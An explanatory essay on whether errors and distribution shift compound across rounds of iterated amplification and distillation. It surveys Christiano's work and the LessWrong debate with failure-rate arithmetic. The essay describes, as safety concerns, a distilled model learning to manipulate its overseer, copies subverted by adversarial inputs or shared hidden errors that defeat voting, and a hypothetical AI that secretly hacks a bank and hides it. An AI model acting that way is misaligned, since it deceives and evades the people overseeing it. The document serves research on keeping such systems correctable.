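# Whether distribution shift compounds over rounds of amplification and distillation

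## How the training loop works and what can shift in it

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI models on tasks that are too large for a person to carry out or check. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. A model learns from a training signal, usually a set of correct answers or a score for each attempt. A short program can supply this signal for some tasks, for example by checking that a list is in order. A person can supply it for many others, for example by labelling photographs or demonstrating how to drive. For a transit plan, nobody can readily supply it without building the system and waiting ten years to see how well it works.

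The method relies on people being able to break a question they cannot answer whole into smaller ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a person defending servers and routers asks separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Copies of the model answer these smaller questions, the person combines the answers, and the result becomes a training example for the model. The improved model then helps with larger questions.

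The model's own answers go into its later training data, and each new stage brings kinds of questions it has not been trained on. Models tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs. The resulting mistakes could enter the next stage's training data and cause more mistakes, or they could stay small enough not to matter.

### One round

The overseer, H, is a person, and X is the model in training. H can call on several copies of X, and Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for H and the copies working together. In the version of amplification they built, H receives a question Q and poses a subquestion. A copy of X returns a subanswer, H reads it and poses the next subquestion, and so on for a fixed number of steps. H then gives an answer A to the original question.

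In the distillation step that follows, the researchers train X by supervised learning. They show it each question Q paired with the team's answer A, and X learns to predict A from Q in one step. This training doesn't use the subquestions, and X may reach the answer by a quite different route.

A round, numbered t, is one amplification followed by one distillation, and X_t is the model after round t. Before round 1 the model answers at random, so it gives H no useful help, and X_1 mostly learns to answer the simple questions that H can answer alone. From then on, if all goes well, H working with copies of the model is always somewhat better than the model alone, and each distillation trains the model to match that better performance.

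In the 2018 implementation, however, the rounds overlapped because answering and training ran in parallel. To save H's time, the researchers also trained a second model, H′, to imitate H's choices, and H′ then stood in for H when they generated X's training data. H itself was a hand-written algorithm that broke up the questions, not a person. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) comes closer to having separate rounds. It sorts tasks into levels of difficulty. The model learns the easiest level from given solutions, solves tasks one level up by breaking them into easy ones, trains on the results, and moves up again.

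The team gives better answers than the single model, but the number of model calls it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In an example from Evans and colleagues, 384 × 19 splits into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and each of these splits again, down to single-digit products and multiplications by ten. Distillation replaces a whole branch of this tree of subproblems with one call. Evans and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy, because they think a model is unlikely to copy the slower process perfectly.

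### A sum in two rounds

Suppose X can add two-digit numbers, and H knows only how to split longer numbers into two-digit blocks and write the blocks' sums end to end. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which cites iterated amplification as a precedent for its method, uses this rule in one experiment. To add 1133 and 2244, H asks X for 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, gets 33 and 77, and correctly writes 3377. To add 1160 and 2245, H asks for 11 + 22 and 60 + 45 and gets 33 and 105. Both subanswers are right, but H writes 33105 instead of 3405 because the rule doesn't carry the 1 in 105 into the left-hand block.

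Distillation trains X on both results. In round 2 the questions have eight digits, and H now delegates four-digit sums. The first two rows below are examples from Shin and colleagues. The last row extends them by one round, assuming that X has learned the faulty label.

| Round | Question | Subanswers from X | H's answer, used as the label | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1133 + 2244 | 33 and 77 | 3377 | 3377 |
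| 1 | 1160 + 2245 | 33 and 105 | 33105 | 3405 |
| 2 | 11331160 + 22442245 | 3377 and 33105 | 337733105 | 33773405 |

The error in round 2 came entirely from round 1, through training. The joining rule did no harm, because no carry crosses the middle of those eight-digit numbers, and H would have written the true sum if the subanswers had been correct. An overseer who knew how to carry would have prevented the error in round 1. In round 2 the same overseer would still go wrong, unless they noticed that 33105 is far too large to be the sum of 1160 and 2245.

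X may not learn the faulty label. It is also trained on many correct sums, so it might learn the true rule of addition despite some bad examples. Much of the disagreement over compounding is about how often this happens.

### Distribution shift and self-training

Here, a distribution is how often each kind of input comes up. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a system's training data and the inputs it now receives, and an input is off-distribution if it is rare or absent in the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cases. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input does not. For example, a dog in a raincoat is still a dog, even if no dog in the training pictures wore one. Under semantic shift, the relation between inputs and answers differs between training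 and use. Evans and colleagues expect a distilled model to make larger errors off-distribution, and expect this to cause trouble during the loop and after it.

Self-training means training a model on labels or text that it or its predecessor produced. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) surveys the classic form, in which a classifier first learns from a small set of labelled examples. It then labels part of a large unlabelled pool, usually the part where it is most confident, and learns again from the enlarged set. The labels it made are called pseudo-labels, and training treats them as correct. Iterated amplification is self-training with composed labels, which are pseudo-labels for hard problems built from the model's answers to easier parts. The 33105 above is an incorrect composed label.

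### Three things that can move

"Distribution shift" in this loop can mean a change in the questions put to the model, in the accuracy of the training labels, or in the material the overseer has to judge. These changes have different causes, and any one of them can happen without the others.

The questions in round t, including subquestions, follow a distribution D_t. In the addition example, D_1 contains four-digit sums and the two-digit sums they are broken into, and D_2 contains eight-digit and four-digit sums. This is covariate shift, since the right answer to each sum is the same in every round. Labels can stay accurate even when the questions change a lot. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on sums of up to 16 digits, written with the units digit first. They then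 had it label sums one digit longer in each round and trained it on its own answers. It stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits.

Label accuracy is the share of training labels that are correct. Within a round, it can fall during distillation, because X copies the team imperfectly, and during amplification, because the team often needs several correct subanswers to produce one correct answer. Christiano and colleagues saw small losses at both points. Shin and colleagues separate component error, where a subanswer is wrong, from composition error, where the subanswers are right but the rule for combining them is wrong. Better models reduce only component error. Reducing composition error requires a better rule or a filter that removes the cases where the rule fails.

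Labels can also get worse when the distribution of questions stays the same. In classic self-training, the unlabelled examples come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, yet Amini and colleagues report a known snowball effect, in which wrong pseudo-labels lead to more wrong pseudo-labels. In Tamang and colleagues' terms, this is closer to semantic shift, because the relationship between inputs and answers in the training data now differs from the true one.

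The overseer's material is whatever H has to read and act on, mainly the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues ran into a shift in this material with H′, the model that imitates H. H′ has to predict how H will respond to subanswers from X, and X keeps changing, so they had to keep retraining H′. A human overseer can face the same shift. Suppose X answers the same questions before and after some round, and gets one four-digit sum in a hundred wrong each time. Before the round, its wrong answers look like 33105, which has a digit too many, and H throws them out. Afterwards they look like 3305, the same sum with the carry dropped. X is as accurate as before, but its errors are much harder for H to catch, and the labels may then get worse.

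These changes tend to occur together in realistic tasks. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise passages of a novel, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Above the lowest level, the input is text that a model wrote, so each round of training changes the inputs the model receives next. The people who compare its outputs also work from these changed inputs. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift and report that it is more severe at higher levels, though they did not measure it systematically. They also found that more training at the lowest level generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. A shift in inputs therefore need not be harmful, because sometimes the inputs are unfamiliar as a result of having improved.

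It helps to consider the three shifts separately because most of the available evidence bears on only one or two of them. The experiment on longer and longer sums tests what happens when the questions shift and a model labels them itself. It has no overseer, so it doesn't show whether a person could have judged the answers. Work on a fixed pool of examples isolates the effect of the labels and doesn't test new questions.

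### The coverage condition

Christiano and colleagues state that, for the method to succeed, the question distribution must be broad enough to cover every subquestion asked while computing Amplify^H(X), as well as the questions people care about in themselves. If a subquestion never appears in training, X gets no practice at it, but H still relies on X's answer.

The simpler questions that harder ones depend on must also appear often enough in training, as one of their tasks illustrates. The model sees a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to some item in the same set, and has to find where an item ends up after k applications of the rule, for k from 2 to 63. The decomposition halves k each time, so a question with k = 63 depends on questions with k = 31, then 15, 7 and 3. The researchers picked a band at random (2 to 3, 4 to 7, and so on up to 32 to 63) and then a number within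 it, which gives each band a fifth of the training questions. If they had drawn k evenly from the whole range, more than half of the questions would have had k of 32 or more, and only about 3 per cent would have had k = 2 or 3, on which all the others depend.

They could do this because they knew the whole decomposition in advance. In a more realistic setting, they write, one might start from a distribution D_0 of questions that are interesting in themselves, and the system's designer would have to build a suitable training distribution from it. This looks hard when later subquestions depend on earlier answers. Shin and colleagues use the question of what year the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. The first subquestion is who issued it, and the answer, King George III, is used to form the second, which is when he died. If the model names someone else at the first step,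 the second subquestion will be about the wrong person. Errors in the answers can therefore change D_t, and the designer may not have planned for the subquestions that result.

### The question in precise form

Some game-playing programs also alternate between a slow search and a network that learns to imitate it. Examples are the Hex player in Anthony, Tian and Barber's *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and AlphaZero, the chess program in Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The rules of the game determine the result of every finished game, so these programs get a signal from outside the loop. Iterated amplification has no such signal, because what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how the overseer combines the subanswers.

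Let e_t be the chance that X_t gives a wrong answer to a question drawn from D_t, and let c_t be the same chance for a second model trained on the same questions with correct labels. Compounding is growth in the gap e_t − c_t as errors from earlier rounds enter later training data. A rise in e_t alone does not show compounding, because D_t usually gets harder, and a model trained on correct labels would also make more mistakes on harder questions. Christiano and colleagues made a similar comparison on five toy tasks, where the loop came close to ordinary supervised learning.

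How fast the gap grows matters as much as whether it grows. If each round adds one percentage point, seven rounds add seven points. But if every answer depends on two subanswers, a mistake in either makes the answer wrong, and mistakes are independent, then a small error rate roughly doubles each round, and 1 per cent in round 1 becomes nearly 50 per cent by round 7. The question is therefore whether the gap grows with t and, if so, whether it levels off, increases by a steady amount, or multiplies.

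## The case that every round makes the problem worse

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the method was doomed in *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018). He also listed obstacles that he thought might make the method fail, including that amplification might amplify some kinds of error that would be hard to control.

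On LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early AI safety discussion took place, a user called daozaich wrote the reply that deals most directly with distribution shift. *All of daozaich's Comments + Replies* includes it along with Christiano's answers.

### Questions that do not exist yet

daozaich describes a chain of models in which model i trains model i + 1. When model i is not confident about a question, it passes it to model i − 1, and so on down to a human at level 0. The range of questions widens as the models become more capable. In the comment's example, an AI built to maximise paperclip production faces simple supply-chain problems while it is weak, but once it is very capable its questions include how to take over the world.

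Each model therefore has to detect questions that lie outside its training. If it flags a question that it could have answered, it mostly wastes the humans' time. If it misses an unfamiliar question and answers with too much confidence, the answer teaches the next model something false during training, and can lead to a harmful action once the system is in use.

The ability to detect unfamiliar questions has to come from training too. At level i, nobody can sample questions from D_{i+N}, the distribution N rounds later, because the models that will give rise to those questions do not exist yet. This would be harmless if the range of questions widened only slightly compared with the range over which the detector stays reliable, but daozaich considers that a very dangerous assumption.

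Let p_i be the chance that level i misses an unfamiliar question. If misses are independent, the chance of getting through n levels without a miss is (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). This chance stays above some fixed positive value, however long the chain becomes, only if the p_i have a finite sum. The detector would therefore have to keep improving while the questions become less familiar. Any constant positive miss rate, however small, makes the sum infinite. At 1 per cent per level, the chance of no miss is 37 per cent after 100 levels and less than 1 per cent after 500. If the rate starts at 1 per cent and halves at each level, the sum is 2 per cent and the chance of never having a miss is about 98 per cent.

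Nobody needs an unlimited number of rounds, though. With seven rounds at 1 per cent each, the chance of at least one miss is about 7 per cent. At a fixed miss rate, the chance of a mistake grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels while it is small, not exponentially as the comment describes. The chance of having no mistake does shrink exponentially. A short chain becomes dangerous if the miss rate itself rises. If it starts at 1 per cent and doubles every round, the chance of at least one miss in seven rounds is about 82 per cent. Future questions are hard to sample, which is a reason to expect some rise, but we can't tell from this how large it would be. These figures assume one unfamiliar question per level, and a real system would face many.

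The p_i also measure something different from e_t, the share of questions that X_t gets wrong. If e_t stayed at 1 per cent, with no compounding, the chance of having avoided every serious mistake would still fall from round to round. A stable error rate is therefore not enough for someone worried about a single irreversible action.

Christiano replied that the method doesn't quite work as the comment describes. The model at level i − 1 generally takes no more compute to run than the model at level i. The overseer handles hard questions mainly by breaking them into simpler pieces, not by passing them down to a weaker but more robust model. An unfamiliar question should therefore turn into familiar ones after enough steps. But he agreed that the distribution shifts as amplification goes on, and that the designer needs a guarantee about questions they cannot yet sample. He called this pretty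 hard, though easier than the whole problem of making AI safe, and he thought that only an especially bad kind of failure had to be ruled out.

His correction removes the chain of hand-offs, but some part of the system still has to do the detector's job. Either X has to signal that it can't answer a subquestion, or the overseer has to notice that the subanswer is unreliable. Questions from D_{i+N} become available for training once the loop reaches round i + N, but by then earlier models have helped to produce the labels. A weakness that nobody could have tested for in round i may already have affected those labels.

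Replacing the chain with a single system that trains on its own output doesn't obviously help. In a comment, daozaich expects such a system to drift into a culture of its own. Testing for drift would be difficult because a system that looks stable at one level of capability can become unstable at the next. daozaich makes an exception for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. Games are an intermediate case. A program can play against its own earlier versions, but beating the previous version doesn't prove progress, because version A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A.

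### Safe on the old tasks, unknown on the new ones

Sampling future questions is difficult partly for practical reasons. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong (2018) raises a more basic objection to what the method tries to preserve. He writes A[n] for the model after n rounds, T[n] for the tasks it takes on, and P[n] for the policies it can choose among, which roughly measure its power. A system is aligned if it acts in people's interests, and Armstrong argues that whether it does so nearly always depends on T and P. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. If it gained that influence, it could become harmful even though its goals hadn't changed.

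Armstrong accepts that if A[n] is safe on its own tasks and with its own options, a process could probably keep A[n+1] safe on those same tasks and with those same options. But the method needs A[n+1] to be aligned on its new tasks, T[n+1], using its new options, P[n+1]. An argument by induction would start from a safe model and show that each round preserves safety. Here the property to be preserved changes every round, so checking the new model on the old tasks doesn't complete the inductive step.

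Breaking up tasks adds to the difficulty, because a subtask can look harmless out of context. In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI driving someone to an important meeting has to decide whether to run over a pigeon. The right choice depends on whether this is a common city pigeon or the last male of its species, and on how much the meeting matters. The overseer could give every copy the full context, but then there would be little point in splitting the work. The alternative is to write down in advance every trade-off a copy might face, and Armstrong thinks that for complex tasks this is as hard as the original problem.

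This shows only that success on the old tasks doesn't guarantee alignment on the new ones, not that alignment will fail. Good behaviour often carries over, as it did when Lee and colleagues' model labelled longer and longer sums for itself. But the rule for addition is the same at every length, whereas in Armstrong's examples the right action depends on what the system can do and what else is at stake, and both change as it becomes more capable.

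Armstrong also gives a reason to expect the change to be harmful. Suppose H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains A[n+1] to produce plans that H will quickly accept. Armstrong expects that a few more rounds of this could make the model extremely good at manipulating H. By then, H would be relying on the same models to detect the manipulation. Screening for corrupted models could make things worse, because it also selects for corrupted models that look honest. The system that Christiano and colleagues built doesn't have copies compete in this way, so the strength of this pressure depends on how the overseer uses them.

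Without a fixed target, the rounds take what Armstrong calls a "random walk in the space of minds". Taken literally, this implies that the distance from the starting point grows fairly slowly. After 100 steps of equal size in random directions, a walk typically ends about 10 steps from where it began. If selection pushes every step in the same direction, the distance is 100 steps. In neither case does the error multiply with each round, as it would have to for a small error to become overwhelming within a few rounds.

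Another entrant, lucarade, reached a similar conclusion even after assuming that the human overseers behave perfectly, that copies of the model can't coordinate against them, and that voting among copies removes any error the copies can recognise. Voting can't remove a hidden error, because all the copies share it. The next amplification uses thousands of copies with the same error, so it shows up in different forms in many subanswers, and distillation trains the next model on all of them.

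Hidden errors could come from gaps in the training data. A human overseer draws on a lifetime of memories, but the model is trained only on what the overseer did. It may therefore learn to connect a decision with the wrong reasons, and behave correctly until circumstances change. lucarade applies this to corrigibility, the disposition to try to help one's operators and accept correction from them. A model might copy the behaviour without learning the concept behind it. Voting would then keep each round close to the one before, which may already have moved away from the human's behaviour. This is a plausible way for error to build up unnoticed, but lucarade doesn't estimate how fast it would happen. A thousand copies with the same flaw also won't necessarily give a thousand times as many wrong answers, since they may all fail on the same few questions.

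### Good parts and bad wholes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that when the overseer combines well-behaved parts, the resulting system may not behave well. He imagined many good people who each operate one small element of a computer by following written rules. None of them understands the program, so their good character has no effect on what it does. Proponents of iterated amplification therefore need a further reason to expect that the good qualities of the copies will carry over to the whole.

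Imperfect copying makes this harder. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, and would share the person's other qualities too. A real model would be inexact, and for Yudkowsky the important question is how quickly the good qualities disappear as the imitation gets worse. He thinks this depends on the kind of inexactness. If the model is just like the person but slightly less clever, little is lost. If its outputs are only guaranteed to be close to the person's on some numerical measure, a small difference could still be harmful. If the only guarantee is that humans can't tell the two apart, the model could have any fault that humans can't detect.

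Later rounds imitate a system that already consists of imitations. Because copies of one model tend to share their faults, their small imperfections may not cancel out the way rounding errors partly do in a long sum, where some errors are positive and others negative. Yudkowsky wanted some reason to believe that good qualities would survive both the first imitation and the later imitation of a system built from imitations, but his objection doesn't establish that they would be lost.

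He illustrates the lack of outside feedback with a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat if it runs for longer. A second network learns to predict the first one's internal state after 100 steps. The designers start the first network from this predicted state, run it for another 200 steps, train the second network on the result, and repeat. If the original network stops improving after a while, the procedure stops improving too. Nothing in the loop would reveal this, because nobody is scoring finished games.

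AlphaZero avoids this problem because the rules of chess determine who won. Its judge applies those rules to the whole board, without error or help from the model. One participant in the *Prize for probable problems* discussion suggested removing some of these protections, for example by letting the model influence the judge, to see whether training becomes unstable.

Christiano agreed that nobody could count on perfect imitation, and that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he didn't agree that imperfect imitation has to be fatal, because he thinks dangerous behaviour comes from specific training pressures that designers might avoid.

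A related argument, from a commenter called eric_langlois, won $3,000 of the prize money. One proposed defence is to show each copy only a small part of any input, so that no input can manipulate it. But together the copies might still be able to carry out any computation that an input describes, including a harmful one. Attackers can similarly take control of a program by chaining together fragments of its existing code, even when they can't add their own. Limiting what each copy sees could also make such an attack harder for the system to detect. In Shin and colleagues' terms, this is a composition error, so making each copy more accurate wouldn't prevent it.

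### The arithmetic of uncorrected composition

These arguments explain why errors might persist or grow, but mostly not how fast. A simple calculation shows how fast they could grow if nothing counteracted the growth. Suppose each answer requires ten model calls, all ten must succeed, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failure. The answer then fails with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent.

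Distillation produces a model that gives this answer in one call. If it copies the failures exactly, that call fails 9.6 per cent of the time. The next round combines ten such calls, and the failure rate becomes 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. After the third round it is over 99.9 per cent. In general, if the starting failure rate is q, the rate after t rounds is 1 − (1 − q)^(10^t). The distilled model doesn't run the full tree of calls, but it fails as often as the tree would.

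| Round | Calls in the full tree | Failure rate, starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Making the first model ten times more accurate only delays the problem by one round, so initial accuracy can't prevent it in a long loop if the other assumptions hold. The three most important of these are that failures are independent, that nothing corrects them, and that distillation copies them faithfully.

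The argument doesn't require the failures to be fully independent. If two of the ten calls tend to fail on the same questions, fewer answers are affected and the failure rate grows more slowly. It stays at 1 per cent only if all ten calls always fail together. But overlapping failures also make voting less useful, because copies that make the same mistake will agree with one another.

The argument depends on correction being weak. If each answer uses ten calls, composition multiplies a small failure rate by at most ten, so an overseer who finds and repairs 90 per cent of the wrong labels does enough to stop the growth. Repairing half of them only slows it down. The pessimistic case can therefore still hold if the overseer catches many errors, as long as they don't catch nearly all of them.

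The argument also assumes faithful copying. A model that learns the true rule of addition despite some faulty labels will not pass on all of the errors. If it reproduces only a share f of the errors in its training labels, and f is below 10 per cent, the old errors become rarer each round even if nobody corrects the labels. The loop in the 2018 paper performed nearly as well as ordinary supervised learning, so either its initial error rates were tiny or at least one of these assumptions was false.

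Let k be the number of calls that must all succeed, and d the rate of new mistakes that each round adds. When error rates are small, these effects combine to make the next round's failure rate roughly m times the current rate, plus d, where m = k × f × (1 − r). If m is below 1, the failure rate levels off at d/(1 − m). If m equals 1, it rises by d every round, and if m is above 1, it multiplies until most answers are wrong.

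Distribution shift may change both m and d. As questions and subanswers become less familiar, the overseer may catch fewer errors, and the model may make more new ones. With ten calls and faithful copying, an overseer who repairs 95 per cent of wrong labels keeps m at 0.5, so old errors fade. If the repair rate later drops to 85 per cent, m rises to 1.5 and the remaining errors start to multiply. A loop could therefore look stable for several rounds before it begins to fail.

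## The case that the build-up can be contained

Christiano accepted that if researchers simply combine many copies of a model, the failure rate could soon approach 100 per cent, even if it started extremely low. In essays between 2016 and 2018, he proposed adding other steps to the loop. Breaking questions into small pieces would keep each copy away from inputs that might mislead it, and votes among copies would remove occasional failures. He also argued that the loop could tolerate most kinds of mistake, and that a model which tries to be helpful would help repair its own faults.

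### Turning unfamiliar questions into familiar ones

Christiano's reply to daozaich was that enough splitting should turn an unfamiliar question into familiar ones. In *Universality and security amplification*, he applies this idea to attacks, his term for a series of messages that makes a cooperative agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Voting among copies of the agent doesn't help, because copies that read the same argument will all fall for it. Security amplification means organising the copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

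Suppose every question has a measurable complexity. Let k⁰ be the level at which questions become too simple to split further, and let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on an individual. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, the group can split any question at or above kᴬ into pieces below kᴬ, and none of those pieces can be an attack. An attack on the group must therefore be more complex than an attack on an individual. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

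This needs a definition of complexity under which subquestions are simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano imagines a person who generates questions at random by various well-meaning methods. If µ(Q) is the chance of producing question Q, its complexity is k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so rare questions count as complex. Half the time, the person thinks of a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it, so a subquestion is common if many different questions lead to it. For example, "When did this happen?" comes up both when someone asks whether an event caused the Great Depression and when they ask whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has N subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as no parent has more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of the questions that lead to it. With 16 subquestions this fraction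 is 1/32, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

Christiano was sure that this definition would need replacing. The claim that simple questions are safe is easier to test. He estimated that one person producing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would produce 2 million. He expected people deliberately looking for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would. A team could therefore do the equivalent of checking 100 million random questions, which corresponds to about 27 bits of complexity. He thought it fairly safe to assume that a careful overseer would withstand that many questions, but unsafe to assume the same for 10³⁰, or roughly 100 bits. He didn't know where between those figures attacks would begin, or whether questions can be split finely enough to stay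 below that point.

Some attacks should be easy to break up. Suppose a model fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. If each word goes to a different copy, which then answers questions about that word alone, no copy reads the phrase. A misleading argument is harder to break up, because some copy has to judge whether it is good. Christiano hoped that copies could do this piece by piece, for example by asking whether a conclusion follows from two premises without looking at all three in full. He later added a note that this way of splitting inputs could not work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

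Even if security amplification works, it removes only the weaknesses that the model inherited from the human. Training introduces others. The model may fail on a small, ordinary-looking question because its training data had a gap there, and splitting questions into smaller ones will not help if the gap is among the smallest. Christiano treated the weaknesses introduced by training as a separate problem.

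### What a small question leaves out

Some skills are lost when a task is split into parts. *Universality and security amplification* credits Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, with the example of translation. A person may translate a sentence well without being able to explain how, and may need to see the whole sentence to do it. Christiano proposes splitting the task anyway and accepting the loss. After enough splitting, the system might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano calls the result an impoverished overseer, one who can answer only the billion most common questions.

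In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders compares two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can take any request in ordinary language, while a low-bandwidth overseer may only process inputs from a finite set. The finite set is attractive to anyone worried about distribution shift, because the overseer's inputs can never move outside it, and in principle designers could train and test on all of them. The main doubt about the high-bandwidth overseer is whether people can split tasks competently. Saunders asks whether a group could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if none of them understood the subject and each had only 15 minutes with the book.

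Wei Dai argued that being helpful may resemble translating. To split up a request well, a person has to work out what the user means, what the user would object to, and how to keep the user in control. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and the person may be able to apply it only when they see the whole request. An overseer who sees small fragments would tend to read them too literally and could misread an ambiguous request without noticing. This is a harder problem than the one in Armstrong's pigeon example, where the overseer could at least pass on the missing facts, because here the overseer loses the ability to use them.

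The system could try to regain that ability from books or by questioning people. But Wei Dai saw the same difficulty there, because large chunks of material may corrupt the system and small ones won't give it all the information it needs. He concluded that there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

Christiano replied that a system can misunderstand someone while still trying to help them. In Wei Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make money, and it secretly hacks a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano classed this as incompetence, but it would become a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it. Hiding something takes deliberate effort, so he thought designers had a better chance of ruling it out. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that an overseer of small fragments would understand people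 well enough. Christiano agreed that the system needs a minimum level of competence. Assuming iterated amplification works at all, he put the chance of reducing the human's part to small questions, or removing it, at 50 per cent or more. If neither is possible, he wasn't sure anyone could give a formal guarantee when the distribution shifts.

Splitting a task can also go wrong when every piece looks harmless. Suppose the overseer asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The second question leads the system to pursue a description of the user's values as far as it can, with no reason to check the description, which may be mistaken. Christiano preferred to ask what the system should do given its best guess about the user's values, because a sensible answer might be to find out more. He also said that overseers would need a theory of which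 kinds of optimisation cause such trouble, and that researchers had yet to develop one. Until they do, it remains unproven that overseers can split tasks safely.

### Voting among copies

Christiano uses the term "reliability amplification" for trying to make rare failures rarer. He assumes that, for any question, each copy is sound with probability 1 − ε and works against the overseer with probability ε. In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

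If two or more of the three copies are bad, the system will probably choose a bad proposal, but for small ε the probability of having that many bad copies is only about 3ε². Having exactly one bad copy is much more common, with a probability of about 3ε. If the system then picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time and fail with probability ε, just like a single copy. Any benefit therefore comes from the sound copies' ability to recognise good proposals. If they always can, the failure rate falls from ε to at most a constant times ε². Christiano regarded this as the best case and thought it more likely that the rate would fall by some fixed factor.

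Engineers use majority votes to protect computers from faults, but a computation usually has one right answer. When a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, three sound copies may each propose a different one, and unless they can agree, voting can't push the failure rate below 1 per cent. A series of decisions is harder still, because the group may commit to one copy's plan, and if that copy later fails, the others may not know how to continue. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the rest can also sway the choice between two sound proposals towards the one more likely to fail.

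If three copies fail independently, each with probability ε, and two sound copies always win the vote, then the vote fails with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. If each answer needs ten such votes, all of which must succeed, and distillation copies the result exactly, then the next model fails with probability 1 − (1 − 3ε² + 2ε³)^10, or about 0.3 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent without voting.

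| Round | Starting at 1% | Starting at 3% | Starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 0.027% | 2.0% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.0002% | 1.2% | 39% |

With ten votes per answer, the threshold is near 3.5 per cent. A failure rate below it shrinks every round, though slowly at first if it starts close to the threshold, and a rate above it grows. An answer that depends on ten votes fails about 30ε² of the time when ε is small, which is less than ε only if ε is below roughly 1/30. With 100 votes per answer, the threshold drops to about a third of one per cent. Splitting questions more finely therefore makes individual questions safer but also makes the system more sensitive to ordinary failures.

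These figures are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the copies fail independently. If the three copies always fail on the same questions, a vote fails as often as a single copy. Ten votes then raise the failure rate from 1 per cent to 9.6 per cent, the same as ten single calls, although the system has made thirty. Partial overlap can also cancel the benefit. If all three copies share just a tenth of their failures, ten votes will fail at least about as often as a single copy did before, however low the starting rate, so voting no longer brings the rate down.

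This matters for distribution shift because copies of X differ only through randomness in how they produce their answers or through what the overseer tells them. A vote may remove a random slip, but it is much less likely to remove a shared error of the kind lucarade described. One reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that the scheme makes things worse on questions where copies are likely to fail. Christiano leaves such questions to security amplification, which he says can't remove the weaknesses that training introduces.

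### What reliability costs

Voting uses up effort. Copies that spend time criticising one another's proposals have less time to think about their own, so the group may be less capable than the same copies working on the task directly. Christiano needed the gains from amplification to exceed this cost, and he wrote the condition as

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Here Δ′ is the capability that one step of ordinary amplification adds, and R′ is the factor by which it multiplies the failure rate. Δ is the capability lost in one step of reliability amplification, and R is the factor by which that step divides the failure rate. Reversing the increase in failure rate from one ordinary step takes log R′/log R reliability steps, each of which reduces capability by Δ. The condition requires Δ′ to be larger than the total capability lost in those steps.

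For example, suppose that ordinary amplification makes failures ten times as common and each vote halves them. Getting back to the original failure rate takes about 3.3 votes, since 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. The loop then makes progress only if amplification adds more than 3.3 times as much capability as one vote removes. If each vote reduced failures tenfold, amplification would only need to add more capability than one vote removes. In the best case, where voting takes ε to O(ε²), R grows as failures become rarer, and for a small enough ε the condition almost always holds.

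The algebra is sound, but Christiano had no measurements of these quantities. He thought the condition was quite plausible but far from certain, and that cascading failures could be fatal to the method if reliability amplification worked badly. The system's reliability also can't exceed limits set by the human overseer and the learning procedure, however many votes it holds.

He expected less trouble if the model learned from scores for its actions (reinforcement learning) than if it learned by imitating examples. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the overseer gives a wrong one 1 per cent of the time, the average score for any action changes by at most 0.01, so an action that the overseer strongly disapproves of will still score badly on average. But a model trained by imitation may reproduce the occasional bad example.

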